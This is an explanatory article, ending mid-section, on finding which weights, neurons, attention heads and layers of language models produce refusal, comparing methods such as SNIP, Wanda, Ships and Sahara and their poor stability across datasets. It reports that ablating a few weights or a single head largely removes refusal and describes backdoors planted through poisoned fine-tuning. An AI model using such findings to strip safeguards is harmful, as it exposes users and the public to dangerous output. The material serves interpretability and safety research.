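# Why safety attribution in language models generalises poorly, and what makes a circuit-finding method reliable

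## What does it mean to attribute safe behaviour to parts of a language model?

Safety attribution is the attempt to identify which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour that matters for safety. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. The most studied safety behaviour is refusal, in which the model declines to help a user with something dangerous. Researchers try to find which of the model's billions of numbers cause it to refuse. This work is part of a wider field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks as well as their inputs and outputs.

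Attributing safe behaviour to parts of a language model assumes that a fairly small set of parts produces it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, call such a set a "safety region", meaning a subset of the model's parameters whose modification directly changes how safely the model behaves. They note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a safety region or how large its pieces should be.

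### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The model then converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

A weight, or parameter, is a number that is set during training and stays fixed afterwards. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt.

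Each layer adds its results to the vectors it receives and passes the sum on. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, they write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

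where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention module has made its addition but before its second module has. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take away or swap a single term and leave the rest of the sum standing. Most of the experiments in this field depend on that.

The attention module moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head's own weights determine which tokens it draws on and what information it copies from them. The other module, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much larger set of intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result.

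A neuron usually means one of those intermediate values in the MLP, but writers on safety attribution often use the word more broadly. Li and colleagues report a definition in which a neuron is a row or column of a weight matrix, in the attention modules as well as the MLPs. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, also extend the term beyond the MLP, to each output of any weight matrix followed by a nonlinear function. Two papers that both report a percentage of "safety neurons" may therefore have counted different things. Component is the neutral word for a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or an edge, which is the connection that carries one unit's output to another.

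### Refusal, backdoors and attack success rate

In safety alignment, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of good answers. They commonly also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. Li and colleagues observe that a model must be able to recognise the harmful meaning of a request, which is ordinary language understanding, before it can decline. A component that matters for refusal may therefore matter just as much for harmless tasks.

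A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model by adding poisoned examples to its fine-tuning data. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger, then gives the output the attacker chose. Yu and colleagues use the same search method to look for the parts that keep a model safe and the parts that make a backdoored model unsafe.

The common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model gives the harmful or attacker-chosen output. When Yu and colleagues disabled the components they had linked to a backdoor, ASR fell from 100% to 0.4%. When they disabled those linked to refusal, it rose from 0.8% to 96.9%. Both the fall and the rise count as successes for the method, because disabling the components almost entirely removed the behaviour linked to them.

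### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means disabling it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the main variants with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". Suppose a researcher suspects that the MLP in layer 10 contributes to this answer. She runs the prompt, replaces that MLP's output with zeros, and lets the later layers run as usual. If "Rome" is no longer the most likely completion, the MLP was contributing something necessary for the answer. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, so many researchers instead use mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset.

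Neither version shows what the MLP contributed. The activations for this prompt reflect that the sentence is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and the answer may suffer if the ablation wipes out any of these. Activation patching narrows the question by bringing in a second prompt, the counterfactual input, that differs in one respect:

1. Run "The Louvre is in" and save the output of the layer-10 MLP.
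2. Run "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of the layer-10 MLP with the saved values.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run of the Colosseum prompt.
4. Repeat for every other MLP.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, sums up a single test of this kind as two prompts and three forward passes, that is, three runs of the model. The score is a subtraction. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the importance of a set of components $S$ for an input $x$ is

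$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is some measure of its output, and $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the replacement values. If "Rome" led "Paris" by 5 points in the ordinary run and leads by 1 after the patch, the MLP scores 4.

The choice of counterfactual determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate components that represent the language. The Louvre patch cannot reveal components that respond the same way to the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, such as those that detect a request for a place, however much the model relies on them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them.

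The direction of the insertion also matters. Inserting values from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while inserting values from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, disabling one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time for necessity will miss both. Real models have similar redundancy in "backup" heads, which become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A small effect from disabling a component is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

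The same procedure also works for refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) pairs a harmful prompt with a harmless one and, during the harmful run, replaces the residual stream at one layer with its values from the harmless run. The measure $M$ is the gap between the logit of the most likely refusal token and that of the most likely compliance token. On a normalised scale, a score of 1 means the patch fully produced the response to the harmless prompt, and 0 means it had no effect. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) works with attention heads instead, and reports that patching out those most involved in refusal significantly raised the attack success rate (ASR) on benchmarks of harmful requests.

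### Circuits

A circuit describes how important components work together, as well as which ones they are. In a graph of the model's computation, where nodes are components and edges are the flow of information between them, a circuit is a small subgraph said to produce a given behaviour.

Barez and colleagues give an example with two attention heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that continues the pattern should predict C. In a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to C and raises C's score. Neither head can do this without the other, so the description should include the edge between them.

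A circuit is faithful to the degree that it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. In practice, researchers define the behaviour with a set of prompts that exercise it, called the identification dataset. They score the model's components on each prompt and average the scores. A "refusal circuit" is therefore strictly the circuit for refusing the requests in that dataset, and it may not describe refusal in general.

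### Measuring overlap

Suppose two searches each return 10 neurons, and 5 neurons appear in both results. The two sets together contain 15 different neurons, so their overlap is 5/15, or about 0.33. This measure, called intersection over union (IoU) or the Jaccard index, runs from 0 for no shared components to 1 for identical sets. The score here is lower than intuition suggests, since half of the neurons in each set also appear in the other.

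The overlap among more than two sets can be calculated in two ways. Li and colleagues divide the number of components common to all the sets by the number found in any of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) average the overlap between each pair of circuits and report the result as structural stability. The two methods can give very different results. For example, if every pair among three sets of 10 neurons shares 5, but only 2 neurons appear in all three sets, the pairwise average is 0.33 and the overlap across all three is 2/17, or 0.12.

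The meaning of an overlap score also depends on the size of the sets. Two random draws of 10 neurons from 1,000 would usually share none, so a score of 0.33 would be far above chance. But two random halves of a model's neurons would score about 0.33 by chance, because they would share about a quarter of all the neurons and cover about three quarters between them. Overlap also measures only whether the sets contain the same neurons, and two sets with none in common might both control refusal if the model has redundant routes to it.

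### Four meanings of "generalise"

The claim that a safety attribution result generalises can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Attributing safe behaviour to parts of a model may mean claiming that different identification datasets lead to the same components in that model. Li and colleagues call this convergent identifiability. They argue that a real safety region should pass this test even when one dataset covers, say, drugs and another covers cybercrime, because the region should be a property of the model, which does not change between the two searches. However, a model may handle different harms with different components, and Li and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that safety mechanisms are distributed and depend on the input. In that case, there is no single set of components to find, and a set obtained from one dataset would cover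 only some of the harms.

Another claim is functional transfer, which means that components found in one setting still control behaviour in another, such as under a different attack or on a different task. The researcher searches only once, so the test does not involve overlap between sets of components. For example, to test whether components found with plainly worded requests also govern the response to disguised ones, the researcher ablates those components and measures ASR on the disguised requests.

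The claim that a procedure works on another model is the easiest to misread, because a procedure can succeed on several models while finding different components in each. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, explains that the number of a head within its layer is arbitrary. If two models differ only in their random starting values, there is no reason to expect the same function in the same numbered head. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia models, with nine training runs of each. Strong attention of this kind emerged at around the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but the locations of the heads varied considerably more.

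The components that perform a task can also change within one model during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and finds that heads join and leave it while the underlying algorithm stays much the same. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that earlier work has documented different specific circuits for the same task across model families. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge too, and find less support for the strong form. So a paper that reports success on several model families may have shown that its search method works across them, but it has not shown that the list of heads from one model can be used on another.

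Finally, an author may mean that the result stays the same when the method's settings change but the model and data do not. The researcher chooses what to insert in place of a component's output, whether to combine scores by mean or median, and how high a component must score to stay in the circuit. None of these choices changes the model, so a result that shifts with them partly reflects the researcher's decisions. Méloux and colleagues measure this sensitivity separately from the effect of drawing a new sample of data.

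### Freezing, repairing and monitoring

These distinctions matter because people want to use the components they find. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data look harmless. A developer who knew which parameters were responsible for refusals could freeze them and fine-tune the rest. She could also repair them afterwards. Li and colleagues cite work in which repairing damaged safety parameters restored safe behaviour without reducing accuracy on the new task. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including adjusting individual neurons and steering a model's internal vectors while it runs. Barez and colleagues add another use, monitoring internal activity for signs of trouble.

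Each use of safety attribution depends on a different claim. For freezing to work, the components must protect against requests outside the dataset used to identify them. A monitor has to keep working when an attacker changes tactics. A company that repeats the whole search on every new model needs only a procedure that can be applied to each model and gives a reliable answer each time. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

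Studies disagree on whether freezing a model's safety region during fine-tuning preserves safe behaviour. Li and colleagues report that Shen Li and colleagues (2025), who froze whole layers, and Zhao and colleagues (2025), who froze neurons, both found that it did. They report that Wei and colleagues (2024), who froze individual weights, found that it did not protect the model against fine-tuning attacks. The three teams also differed in how they chose what to freeze.

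## How do current methods pick out safety components?

Most methods for choosing safety components follow the same basic steps. Researchers run a model on harmful requests, score each component by how much it matters on those requests, rank the components and keep those above a cut-off. Researchers choose the scoring formula, the requests and the cut-off, and changing any of these can change which components they keep.

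### Scoring single weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used two scores from pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting its lowest-scoring weights. They computed the scores on refusals of harmful requests and examined the highest-scoring weights. They call single weights "neurons", a word other papers use differently.

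The SNIP score starts from the model's loss on a refusal, $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(x_{\text{response}} \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$. The loss is low when the model gives the refusal a high probability. For a weight $W_{ij}$ and an example $x$, the score is

$$I(W_{ij}, x) = |W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)|$$

The gradient, $\nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)$, measures how fast the loss changes with the weight. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues then average the scores over the dataset. Each score covers the removal of a single weight, so it can miss the effect of removing many together. The absolute value also discards the direction of the change, so a weight that opposes refusal can score as highly as one that supports it.

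Wanda, the other score, uses no loss or gradient. Each weight multiplies one of its layer's inputs, so its contribution to the output depends on the size of both:

$$I(W) = |W| \odot \left(\mathbf{1} \cdot \|X_{\text{in}}\|_2^{\top}\right)$$

Here $X_{\text{in}}$ holds the layer's inputs at every token of the refusals, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each weight's score is its absolute value times the norm of its input, which is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values across those tokens. The score relates to safety only because the inputs come from refusals.

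Suppose one output of a layer has four incoming weights, and two sets of harmful requests produce different input norms.

| Weight | Size | Input norm, set A | Score, set A | Input norm, set B | Score, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $w_2$ | 0.5 | 3 | **1.5** | 1 | 0.5 |
| $w_3$ | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | **1.2** |
| $w_4$ | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |

A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring weight would choose $w_2$ with set A and $w_3$ with set B, even though the weights are the same in both cases. They would not choose $w_1$, the largest weight, with either set.

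Wei and colleagues drew their harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, using 420 to find weights and 100 to test the result. They collected refusals from Llama2-7B-chat and sampled 128 request-and-refusal pairs to compute the scores. Using only the opening words of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", instead of the whole refusal made little difference.

Two less visible choices also affect the result. Wei and colleagues rank the weights within each row of a matrix and select the same percentage from every row, including rows that have little to do with refusal. They also prune the model one layer at a time and recompute each layer's output before moving to the next, so the inputs to later layers already reflect the weights removed from earlier ones.

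### Removing the weights that serve other tasks

The highest-scoring weights turned out to matter for much more than refusal. When Wei and colleagues removed them, the model lost its safety, but its average accuracy on six general tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They therefore scored the weights a second time on ordinary instructions, after filtering out examples related to safety, and subtracted one list from the other:

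$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

The method selects weights that are in $S^s(q)$, the top $q$% for safety, but not in $S^u(p)$, the top $p$% for utility, meaning general usefulness. Wei and colleagues used only SNIP for this step because it had done slightly better than Wanda in early experiments. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 1 under ordinary prompting and two kinds of attack, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

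The 3% figure depends on the chosen trade-off between ASR and accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried values of $p$ and $q$ from 0.1 to 90 and reported the combinations with the best trade-off. Their result shows that a small set of weights is enough to disrupt refusal, but 3% is not the natural size of the model's safety region, because a different trade-off would give a set of a different size.

Subtraction can also make the result more sensitive to the data. In the example above, the top two weights are $w_2$ and $w_1$ with set A, and $w_3$ and $w_1$ with set B. If $w_1$ is also the top weight for utility, subtracting it leaves only $w_2$ with set A and only $w_3$ with set B, so the two results no longer overlap. Subtraction removes weights that score highly on all kinds of text, which are also the weights most likely to appear in both lists. Li, Su and colleagues found that overlap between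 real safety regions fell after this step.

Wei and colleagues applied the same idea to directions in a layer's output. Their method, ActSVD, uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. They compute

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W$$

where $\Pi^s$ keeps the directions that matter most on refusals and $I - \Pi^u$ removes those that matter on ordinary instructions. Subtracting $\Delta W$ from the weights raised ASR sharply while altering fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix.

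To check the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the weights ranked lowest for safety. Llama2-7B-chat became slightly more resistant to attack whichever score they used. On the 13B version, resistance to one kind of attack improved slightly with SNIP but got worse with Wanda, so the two scores disagree at least about which weights are irrelevant to safety.

### Neurons that matter on every harmful request

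Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose method Li, Su and colleagues call SafeNeuron, treat a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix. As Li, Su and colleagues describe the method, a neuron's score on a harmful request is how much the model's internal representation changes when the researcher removes that neuron. The neurons with the top $m$ scores in each matrix count as activated. In the published code, $m$ is 1,000 for the attention matrices and 2,000 for the MLP matrices. The safety region consists of the neurons consistently activated across the harmful requests in the dataset.

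Averaging can include a weight in the region because it scores very high on a few requests. SafeNeuron instead requires consistency across requests, which should favour neurons with a more general role. But if "consistently" means on every request, adding requests can only shrink the region. A neuron that ranks 1,001st in an attention matrix on one of 200 requests would drop out, however important it was on the other 199.

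Consistency across harmful requests also does not show that a neuron is specific to harm. A neuron that helps the model read English would matter on all 200 requests, as it would on 200 questions about cooking. Telling general neurons from harm-specific ones requires comparing their effects on harmful and harmless text.

### Neurons that change during safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of the same model. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b on general conversations, then trained each further on a dataset about harmlessness. For the second stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neurons that behave differently after the second stage are their candidates. Written more simply than in their paper, the change score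 of a neuron is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(b_t - a_t\right)^2}$$

The model before safety training generates an answer to each prompt in the dataset. $T$ is the total number of tokens in all these answers, and $b_t$ and $a_t$ are the neuron's activations at token $t$ before and after safety training. The formula gives the typical size of the difference between these activations. Both models process the same answers, so the difference cannot come from different wording.

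The comparison makes sense only if a given neuron does the same job in both versions. Chen and colleagues therefore used a light form of fine-tuning called (IA)³, which multiplies activations by learned factors and leaves the original weights alone. They applied it only to the MLPs, so safety training could not alter the attention heads directly. Whatever the model learned about safety had to come through the MLPs, where Chen and colleagues then searched.

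A high change score does not prove that a neuron affects safety, since training may also change an answer's tone or length. Chen and colleagues tested for a causal effect by extending activation patching from a single token to a whole answer. For each token of the answer, they ran the safety-trained model, copied the activations of the chosen neurons into the other model, let that model predict the next token, and added the token to the text.

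Chen and colleagues used a separate model to score the safety of the answers, with lower scores meaning safer answers. For Llama2-7b, patching lowered the score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained version's −11.8. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no such effect, which is good evidence that the ranking identifies neurons that affect safety. They set the cut-off at 20,000 neurons because patching about that many recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

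Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, and that the two goals required different activations of the same neurons. If so, subtracting everything that serves utility, as Wei and colleagues do, will remove neurons that refusal depends on. The remaining neurons may serve only safety but not include all the neurons that safety needs.

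### Ships: scoring attention heads by removing them

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored attention heads by disabling them one at a time in two ways. "Scaling contribution" multiplies the head's value matrix, which determines what information it copies, by a number close to zero, so the head outputs almost nothing. "Undifferentiated attention" shrinks the query or key matrix, which together determine where the head attends. The head still contributes to the residual stream, but it spreads its attention evenly, so that at position $i$ it gives a weight of $1/i$ to that token and to each one before it.

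The Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, compares the model's output before and after the ablation:

$$\text{Ships}(q_{\mathcal{H}}, \theta_{h_i^l}) = \mathbb{D}_{KL}\left(p(q_{\mathcal{H}}; \theta_{\mathcal{O}}) \,\|\, p(q_{\mathcal{H}}; \theta_{\mathcal{O}} \setminus \theta_{h_i^l})\right)$$

Here $q_{\mathcal{H}}$ is a harmful request, $\theta_{\mathcal{O}}$ is the original model, and $\theta_{\mathcal{O}} \setminus \theta_{h_i^l}$ is the model without head $i$ of layer $l$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

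Zhou and colleagues describe Ships as capturing a change in the probability of refusal, but the formula can give a head a high score whether ablating it lowers or raises that probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only refuse or comply, and that it refuses with probability 0.9. If ablating one head lowers this to 0.7, that head scores 0.12. If ablating another raises it to 0.99, that head scores 0.14 and ranks higher, even though it suppressed refusal.

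Zhou and colleagues argue that any departure from a model's usual refusal probably means a shift towards compliance, because models refuse different harmful requests in much the same way and most heads are redundant. This is reasonable for a model that already refuses almost everything, since it has little room to refuse more, but less secure for a model that often complies. A signed score would show the direction of the change. Yu and colleagues define one for backdoors as the probability of the attacker's chosen output with the head intact minus the probability with the head set to zero.

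Ships found heads with large effects, whatever its weaknesses as a definition. Zhou and colleagues used undifferentiated attention to ablate the top-scoring head for each request, and tested each model on three sets of harmful requests. Average ASR rose from 0.04 to 0.64 on Llama-2-7b-chat, where a single head holds about 0.006% of the parameters, and from 0.27 to 0.55 on Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which is fine-tuned from the same base model.

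Disabling one head was often enough to stop a refusal in this experiment, but the same head was not necessarily responsible each time, because the top-scoring head could differ from one request to the next. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt format. Zhou and colleagues left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, to study safety that comes from the model's weights. With Llama-2's official template and system prompt, ASR rose from zero to a little over 0.3.

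Their attack success rate (ASR) measure counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot", "illegal" and "However". It also counts very short or repetitive answers as harmless. The measure can therefore miss a harmful answer that contains a listed phrase, or count an evasive answer as harmful because it contains none.

### Sahara: searching for a group of heads

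To find heads that matter across many requests, Zhou and colleagues needed a score for a whole dataset. They collect the model's final-layer activations for all the harmful requests and use singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns of variation among the requests. They do this with and without a given head, then add up the angles between the two sets of patterns:

$$\text{Ships}(Q, h) = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_k$$

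Here $Q$ is the set of harmful requests, $h$ is the head, $k$ is the number of patterns the researcher keeps, and each $\phi$ is one of the angles between the patterns before and after the ablation. A large total means removing the head has greatly changed the model's representation of these requests. Only a separate test of ASR can establish whether the model now complies with them.

That test gave stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the first experiment did. Ablating the single head with the highest dataset-level score in Llama-2-7b-chat raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on the Malicious Instruct dataset and by 0.58 on Jailbreakbench.

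The Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, or Sahara, uses the dataset-level score to build a group of heads:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. Ablate the heads already in the group together with one candidate, and compute the score. Do this for every head in the model.
3. Add the candidate that gave the highest score.
4. Repeat until the group reaches the chosen size, which is usually no more than five.

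This is a greedy search. It takes the best option at each step and never goes back, which makes it fast. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, so building a group of three takes about 3,000 tests, while testing every possible group of three would take about 178 million. Zhou and colleagues report that their method needs 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate a full answer after every ablation.

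The drawback is that the search can miss heads that matter only in combination. For example, if heads A and B can each produce a refusal alone, removing either one changes almost nothing, so each might score 0.05, while removing both would score 0.9. If heads C and D score 0.3 and 0.2 separately and 0.5 together, Sahara picks C first, then D as its best partner, and never tests A with B. The backup heads described earlier would create this situation.

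Disabling more heads together added little on Llama-2-7b-chat. Disabling one head raised the attack success rate on Malicious Instruct by 0.63, compared with 0.72 for three heads and 0.66 for five. Vicuna's results were less regular. On Jailbreakbench, the increase grew from 0.24 with one head to 0.41 with three, but on Malicious Instruct it never exceeded 0.15. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline in larger groups to the model producing nonsense when too many heads are disabled, which counts as a failed attack.

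The form of ablation mattered more than the size of the group. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the dataset-level search on Llama-2-7b-chat with scaling contribution, ASR changed by between −0.01 and 0.03. The ten highest-scoring heads under the two forms of ablation barely overlapped. They take this as evidence that safety heads work by extracting information from the request, which undifferentiated attention prevents. On Vicuna, however, scaling contribution raised ASR on Malicious Instruct slightly more than undifferentiated attention did, by an average of 0.13 against 0.11. The explanation may therefore be specific to Llama-2-7b-chat.

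Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention weights of an aligned model with those of its base model, and found that it remained almost as safe. Yet ablating a single head in the aligned model made it much less safe. This suggests that some heads essential to refusal acquired their role before safety training. A method based on what safety training changed, like that of Chen and colleagues, could easily overlook these heads.

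### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for a block of consecutive layers. They put every request in the same template, so every prompt ended with the same token. That token's vector therefore starts out identical for all requests, and any difference in later layers comes from information that attention has brought in from the request.

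They took 100 ordinary questions and 100 malicious ones and drew random pairs 500 times. For each layer $k$, they computed the average of

$$\angle(x_k, m_k) - \angle(x_k, y_k)$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the layer's vectors for two ordinary questions, and $m_k$ is its vector for a malicious one. The result measures how much further apart an ordinary and a malicious question are than two ordinary ones. In four aligned models, this gap was close to zero in the early layers, widened in the middle layers and then levelled off. It did not appear in the base versions, which were available for three of the models. This control makes it less likely that the gap merely reflects the different subject matter of the two sets of questions.

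The gap still gives only a rough location, and it does not show that the layers cause refusals. A component can encode whether a request is harmful without having much influence on the model's response. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama2-7B-chat contained enough information to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy, but removing the most accurate heads disrupted refusal less than removing the weights they found by subtraction.

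Shen Li and colleagues therefore also multiplied the weights in a block of layers by a factor close to 1 and watched how the model's answers changed. Multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious questions it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9.

Moving the edges of the block slightly made little difference to this count, so the search switched to a more sensitive measure, over-rejection, which is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill the process". The safety layers are the block whose scaling changes over-rejection the most. But over-rejection reflects a model's general readiness to refuse, so the search could also pick a block that makes the model more cautious about everything. It also assumes that the important layers are next to each other. Li, Su and colleagues reproduced the first stage but not the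 second.

### NLSR: safety in an add-on to the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute and memory needed to fine-tune a model. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) looks for the safety region inside these small matrices to repair models that fine-tuning has made less safe.

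According to Li, Su and colleagues, the method first trains LoRA weights for safety, then extrapolates from them to obtain a "super" aligned model, intended to be safer than one produced by ordinary training. It then reduces the rank of the LoRA matrices, keeping only their main directions, and selects the top 20% of the remaining parameters by absolute size as the safety region. This last step ignores how the model responds to requests, and the safety data affect the result only through the earlier training.

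The quality of that model therefore limits what the method can find. Yi and colleagues tried several ways of aligning it. When they used plain supervised fine-tuning, the repaired model still had a harmfulness score of 46.6%, the worst result among the alignment methods. They conclude that this training had put weaker safety abilities into the parameters.

### What each method depends on

All these methods return sets of components, but none identifies the edges that would turn a set into a circuit. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier work for this and propose learning the selection by optimisation instead. The table lists what a researcher must supply or decide before each method can produce a result.

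| Method | Unit | Score | Data | Threshold | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP with utility removed | Weight | Estimated change in loss on refusals | 128 harmful requests with refusals, plus ordinary instructions | Top $q$% of each row for safety, minus top $p$% for utility | None |
| Wanda | Weight | Weight size times input norm | 128 harmful requests with refusals | Top share of each row | None |
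| SafeNeuron | Row or column of a weight matrix | Change in representation when removed | 200 harmful requests | Top 1,000 or 2,000 per matrix, consistently across requests | None |
| Change score | MLP neuron | Difference in activation between two models | Prompts from a harmlessness dataset | Top 20,000 | The same model before safety training |
| Ships | Attention head | KL divergence after ablation | One harmful request | Highest score | None |
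| Sahara | Group of attention heads | Angles between representations before and after ablation | A set of harmful requests | Chosen group size, usually up to 5 | None |
| Safety layers | Block of consecutive layers | Angle gap, then effect of scaling on over-rejection | 100 malicious and 100 ordinary questions, then harmless requests that look harmful | Block with the largest effect | None for the search; base models as a control |
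| NLSR | LoRA weight | Absolute size after rank reduction | 2,000 safety examples | Top 20% | A specially built "super" aligned model |

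## Do different sets of harmful requests point to the same components?

Different sets of harmful requests point to many of the same components, far more than chance would produce. But the lists never match completely, and many of the shared components also matter for harmless tasks. Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who repeated the same searches with different requests.

### Ten datasets for each method

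Li and colleagues tested SNIP and Wanda, SafeNeuron, NLSR and the safety-layers method. For the three that score components, they used the dataset from the original paper and nine others of the same size and format. They sampled the nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers sorted by type and severity of harm. Each dataset mixed several kinds of harm.

They measured the overlap across all ten results, then subtracted the utility components, which each method found with ordinary instructions, and measured it again.

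| Method | Model | Overlap across ten sets | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Four models | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Four models | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Four models | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods find patterns specific to each dataset and do not reliably identify a stable safety region.

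The NLSR figures are the hardest to interpret because its ten searches examine different weights. NLSR trains new LoRA weights on each dataset and then searches those, while the other methods search the same finished model for every dataset. The overlap of 0.01 on Mistral may therefore reflect differences in training more than a failure to find an existing region.

### How low is an overlap of 0.29?

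With SNIP and a cut-off of 1%, the overlap on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0.29. If two sets each contain a randomly chosen share $p$ of a model's weights, their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

which is 0.005 when $p$ is 1%. For ten random sets of that size it is about $10^{-19}$. The ten SNIP searches were clearly responding to something they had in common.

A score of 0.29 across ten sets also understates how much the sets agree. A weight missing from even one set does not count as shared, but it still counts towards the total. Suppose ten sets of 100 weights have 80 in common, and the other 20 in each set appear nowhere else. Any two sets then share 80% of their weights, but the overlap across all ten is 80/280, or 0.29. Other arrangements give the same score, but when all ten sets are the same size, as they are for SNIP before the subtraction, the average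 pair always shares at least about two thirds of its weights.

A search based on 128 examples is unlikely to reach the overlap of 1 that Li and colleagues treat as ideal, because weights close to the cut-off will move in and out of the set from one sample to the next. Widening the cut-off from 1% to 9% raised the overlap on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.29 to 0.42 with SNIP, and from 0.57 to 0.72 with Wanda. The overlap rose steadily, whereas it might have peaked at an intermediate size if the region had a definite edge. Li and colleagues suggest that a safety region could be a rough area with no precise boundary.

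Greater-than-chance overlap is only weak evidence that the shared components are specific to harmful requests, however. A Wanda score depends partly on the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so a large weight on an input with large activations will score highly on harmful requests, recipes and tax advice alike. It is more useful to compare the overlap between harmful sets with their overlap with ordinary instructions.

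### The shared components mostly serve other tasks too

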